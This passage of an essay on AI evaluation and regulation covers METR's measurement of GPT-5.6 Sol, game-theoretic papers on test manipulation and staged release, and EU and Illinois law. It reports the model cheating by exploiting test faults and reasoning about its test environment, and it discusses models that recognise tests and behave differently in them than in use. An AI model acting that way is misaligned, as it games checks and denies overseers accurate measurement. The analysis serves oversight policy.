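The following year, an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed how much a model's behaviour can disrupt a measurement. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods the task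 forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

| How METR scores attempts to cheat | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. The interval of 5 to 40 hours covers random error under one scoring rule, not uncertainty about which rule is right. METR considers none of the estimates robust. It relied instead on the general trend in AI and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, and concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

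When the concern is that a model may be too capable, a long time horizon counts against approval. Scoring every attempt to cheat as a failure makes the model look less capable and so favours approval. The regulator should therefore settle the scoring rule before the test, although undetected cheating will still count as success.

Unlike the model that hides a 5% harm rate, GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly. METR found that somewhat reassuring, since it suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed worse tendencies. But METR observed that the model had substantial situational awareness and reasoned about the test environment. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR might become more worried, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. In the naive safety case, by contrast, a cleaner record always makes the system look safer.

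METR thinks tests before release can't settle this question without deep access to the developer's internal systems. Under the terms of its own access, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish the report, and OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

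### Random and refreshed tasks

A provider can also train a model for the tasks in a test and neglect everything else. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) studies an evaluator who knows only some of the tasks that matter to the public. If she publishes a fixed list, the provider has no reason to improve the model on anything else. If she draws one task at random from a private list, the provider improves the model on whatever it thinks might come up. It may overestimate how much she knows, and so work on tasks she has never thought of.

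How well this works depends on the developer's beliefs. Truong and colleagues prove that the public's loss is at most 4B times the distance between the developer's beliefs about the test and the tasks' real importance, where B is the largest difference possible between any two models on one task. The loss is zero if the developer knows every task and expects the test to weight each by its importance to the public.

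A score from one task is very noisy. Drawing k tasks in each round divides the variance by about k, but it also shows the developer more of the evaluator's list. For a developer that starts with correct beliefs about what matters to the public, Truong and colleagues limit the loss after t rounds to

4B × kt/(kt + F),

where F is the number of tasks that exist. The loss can never exceed B, so this limit becomes useless once the fraction passes a quarter, which happens when kt exceeds a third of F. If there are 400 tasks, an evaluator who draws one per round reaches that point after about 133 rounds. One who draws 32 per round gets scores with less than a fifth of the random error, but reaches it after about four rounds.

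The evaluator can recover by adding tasks that she had missed, using incident reports from users or audits of what the test covers. Suppose that in each round she shifts a share ρ (rho) of the test towards a newly discovered gap. If σ is the standard deviation of scores between tasks, Truong and colleagues recommend drawing about

k = σρF / (√(ρF) − σ)

tasks per round. With 400 tasks, a σ of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a ρ of 10%, this gives three or four. At 20% it gives about five, because what the developer has learned goes out of date sooner. With four tasks, however, the average score has a standard error of 25 percentage points, far too large for a decision to approve or reject. The formula gives noise and leakage equal weight, and a regulator could reasonably weight them differently. It could also treat a whole collection of prompts as one task.

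Truong and colleagues checked their theory in a simulation with 400 tasks derived from 48 AI models' results on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions. The tasks drew on eight skills, and the simulated evaluator started with a list of only 90 tasks, covering four of those skills. When the evaluator never corrected the list, the loss grew over 200 rounds, and it grew faster when more tasks were drawn per round. When the evaluator did correct the list, the loss rose at first and then fell. Results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and rarely updated the list, which they say is the default for many benchmarks. The simulation involved no real developers. Frequent updating may also be hard in practice, as HELM, a large public evaluation project, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

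Random tasks make it harder to prepare for particular questions, but they don't hide that a test is taking place. If the 5% model recognises 90% of test prompts, new or old, it still passes the 300-prompt test 22% of the time.

### Whether to hide the order of the tests

In *Testing under Strategic Manipulation*, Qiu and Shan (2026) take a less favourable view of randomness. Their main example is European banks, which report one safety ratio every month and another every quarter. Some banks have reduced their liquid assets before the end of a quarter to improve the quarterly ratio, then restored them.

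In their model, a provider can alter what a test measures without changing its true quality, and larger alterations cost more. The regulator wants to admit as many qualified providers as possible but no unqualified ones. With a single requirement, it can do this by raising the pass mark. Suppose the requirement is a score of 80 and nobody finds it worthwhile to inflate a score by more than 10 points. A pass mark of 90 then keeps out everyone whose true score is below 80. Providers with true scores between 80 and 90 can still pass, but even the honest ones must inflate their scores to do so.

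A provider facing two tests can alter itself for the first and then again for the second. Hiding the order makes this harder, but it also makes passing harder for qualified providers. Qiu and Shan prove that the regulator does best with a known, fixed order and stricter tests. Repeating the tests doesn't help because it only makes passing more burdensome.

Their conclusion changes if the provider's effort really improves the product. In that case, if the two requirements are different enough, a random and undisclosed order is best because it leads providers to meet both at once. This largely reconciles their results with those of Truong and colleagues, who assume that a developer's work on a task always produces real improvement. Randomness is more useful for discouraging providers from working on only one requirement than for preventing them from falsely appearing to meet the requirements.

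Setting the stricter pass mark also requires knowing how much effort or money manipulation takes. If providers had the resources to inflate their scores by 12 points, those with true scores of 78 and 79 would pass as well. Once a model can recognise tests, its provider may need almost no effort or money to make it behave well in them, in which case no pass mark would be strict enough.

### Releasing to some users first

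A limited release provides evidence from real use while fewer people are exposed to the harm. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a policy with two stages:

1. If the risk is uncertain enough, the regulator allows release only to a limited number of users. Otherwise it approves full release immediately.
2. After seeing the results, it either approves the model for everyone or orders its withdrawal.

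They compare this with taxes on the harm that a model does to people other than its user. A tax charged after the damage works if the developer and the regulator agree about the risks. But a developer that expects a tenth of the damage the regulator expects will also expect a tenth of the tax, so it will release too readily. A tax charged in advance could correct for this, but the regulator would need to know the developer's beliefs, and the developer would pretend to be more pessimistic to reduce the bill. A cap on the number of users doesn't require that knowledge.

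The size of the first stage depends on what the regulator can learn from it. Suppose there are a million potential users, a release to 10,000 would reveal the risk for certain, and the chance of revealing it is proportional to the square root of the number of users. A release to 2,500 then has a 50% chance of revealing the risk. By the paper's formula, 2,500 is the best number if the expected net harm from each early user is 100 times the expected benefit of the information to each potential user. A more optimistic developer that put this ratio at 50 would choose 10,000. If it expected no net harm, it would release to everyone immediately.

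Financial regulators already use similar schemes. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened a "regulatory sandbox" in 2015, in which firms try out products on limited groups of customers, and more than 50 other regulators have followed.

If the regulator checked 300 randomly chosen answers to real users from the model at 5%, the chance of finding none harmful would be only about one in five million, because recognising tests would no longer help the model. The monitoring score for licenses that change after release would reach 100 after roughly 200 such answers.

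Guerreiro and colleagues do not model a provider or a system that behaves well during the first stage and changes later. The HP printers show how a delayed change can defeat a trial period. A small release may also end before rare harms appear, and its users bear the risk while the regulator learns. The regulator would have to keep checking the model after full approval and retain the power to withdraw it.

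### Checking that the approved model is the one in use

A provider could also submit a cautious model for testing and sell a different one. A regulator with access to the provider's servers could compare the model files directly. Without that access, it can only compare the models' answers, but a betting score is enough to do this.

Suppose the regulator keeps a copy of the approved model and finds a harmless question that the model answers "yes" half the time. The regulator asks the public service this question repeatedly and keeps a score, which starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.2 after each "yes" and by 0.8 after each "no". If the provider is still using the approved model and the answers are independent, the chance that the score ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. If a replacement model answers "yes" 60% of the time, the score reaches 100 after about 230 answers on average. If the replacement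 answers "yes" 51% of the time, reaching 100 takes about 23,000 answers on average, even with the best choice of multipliers.

A high score shows that the answers have changed but not why. The provider may have installed a safer filter or altered a setting, so the license has to define which changes are allowed. A low score doesn't prove that the models are the same, because they may differ only on questions that weren't asked. The provider could also detect the checks and answer them with the approved model, so the regulator's queries have to look like ordinary customers' queries.

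Even a perfect identity check can't detect a single model that behaves differently in tests and in use. The software that switched modes during emissions tests was also in the cars on the road, so comparing the tested car with the car on sale would have revealed no difference.

### What current law requires

The European Union has given its regulator broad access to models. Article 92 of the AI Act, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, allows the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance when the provider's information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at Union level.

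The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules, which came into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission may request a model's weights (the numbers that determine its answers), its source code, and access to the infrastructure that runs it. It could use this access to compare the tested model with the one in use. It may also order the provider to switch off logging that would record the evaluators' activity, which makes test prompts less likely to leak. In urgent cases, it may keep a model off the market as an interim measure.

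Illinois relies more on auditors. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. From 2028, it requires developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor's pay may not depend on the findings, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this requirement as unique among the state laws it compares, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) confirms that the California and New York laws require no such audit.

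The Illinois auditor checks the developer's procedures and does not have to test the model. The developer writes its own safety framework, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become a catastrophic risk, and the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's requirements. A company could therefore pass the audit with a framework that relies on a test its model can recognise.

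Neither the EU rules on conducting evaluations nor the Illinois audit provisions set a sample size, a permitted error rate or a fee for each attempt. Illinois charges large developers a fee from 2027, but the fee is tied to a disclosure statement renewed at least once a year, so extra private test runs don't increase it. Developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, but the Illinois Act doesn't require them to include the number of attempts that produced those results. An auditor could ask for that number, because the Act gives auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit.
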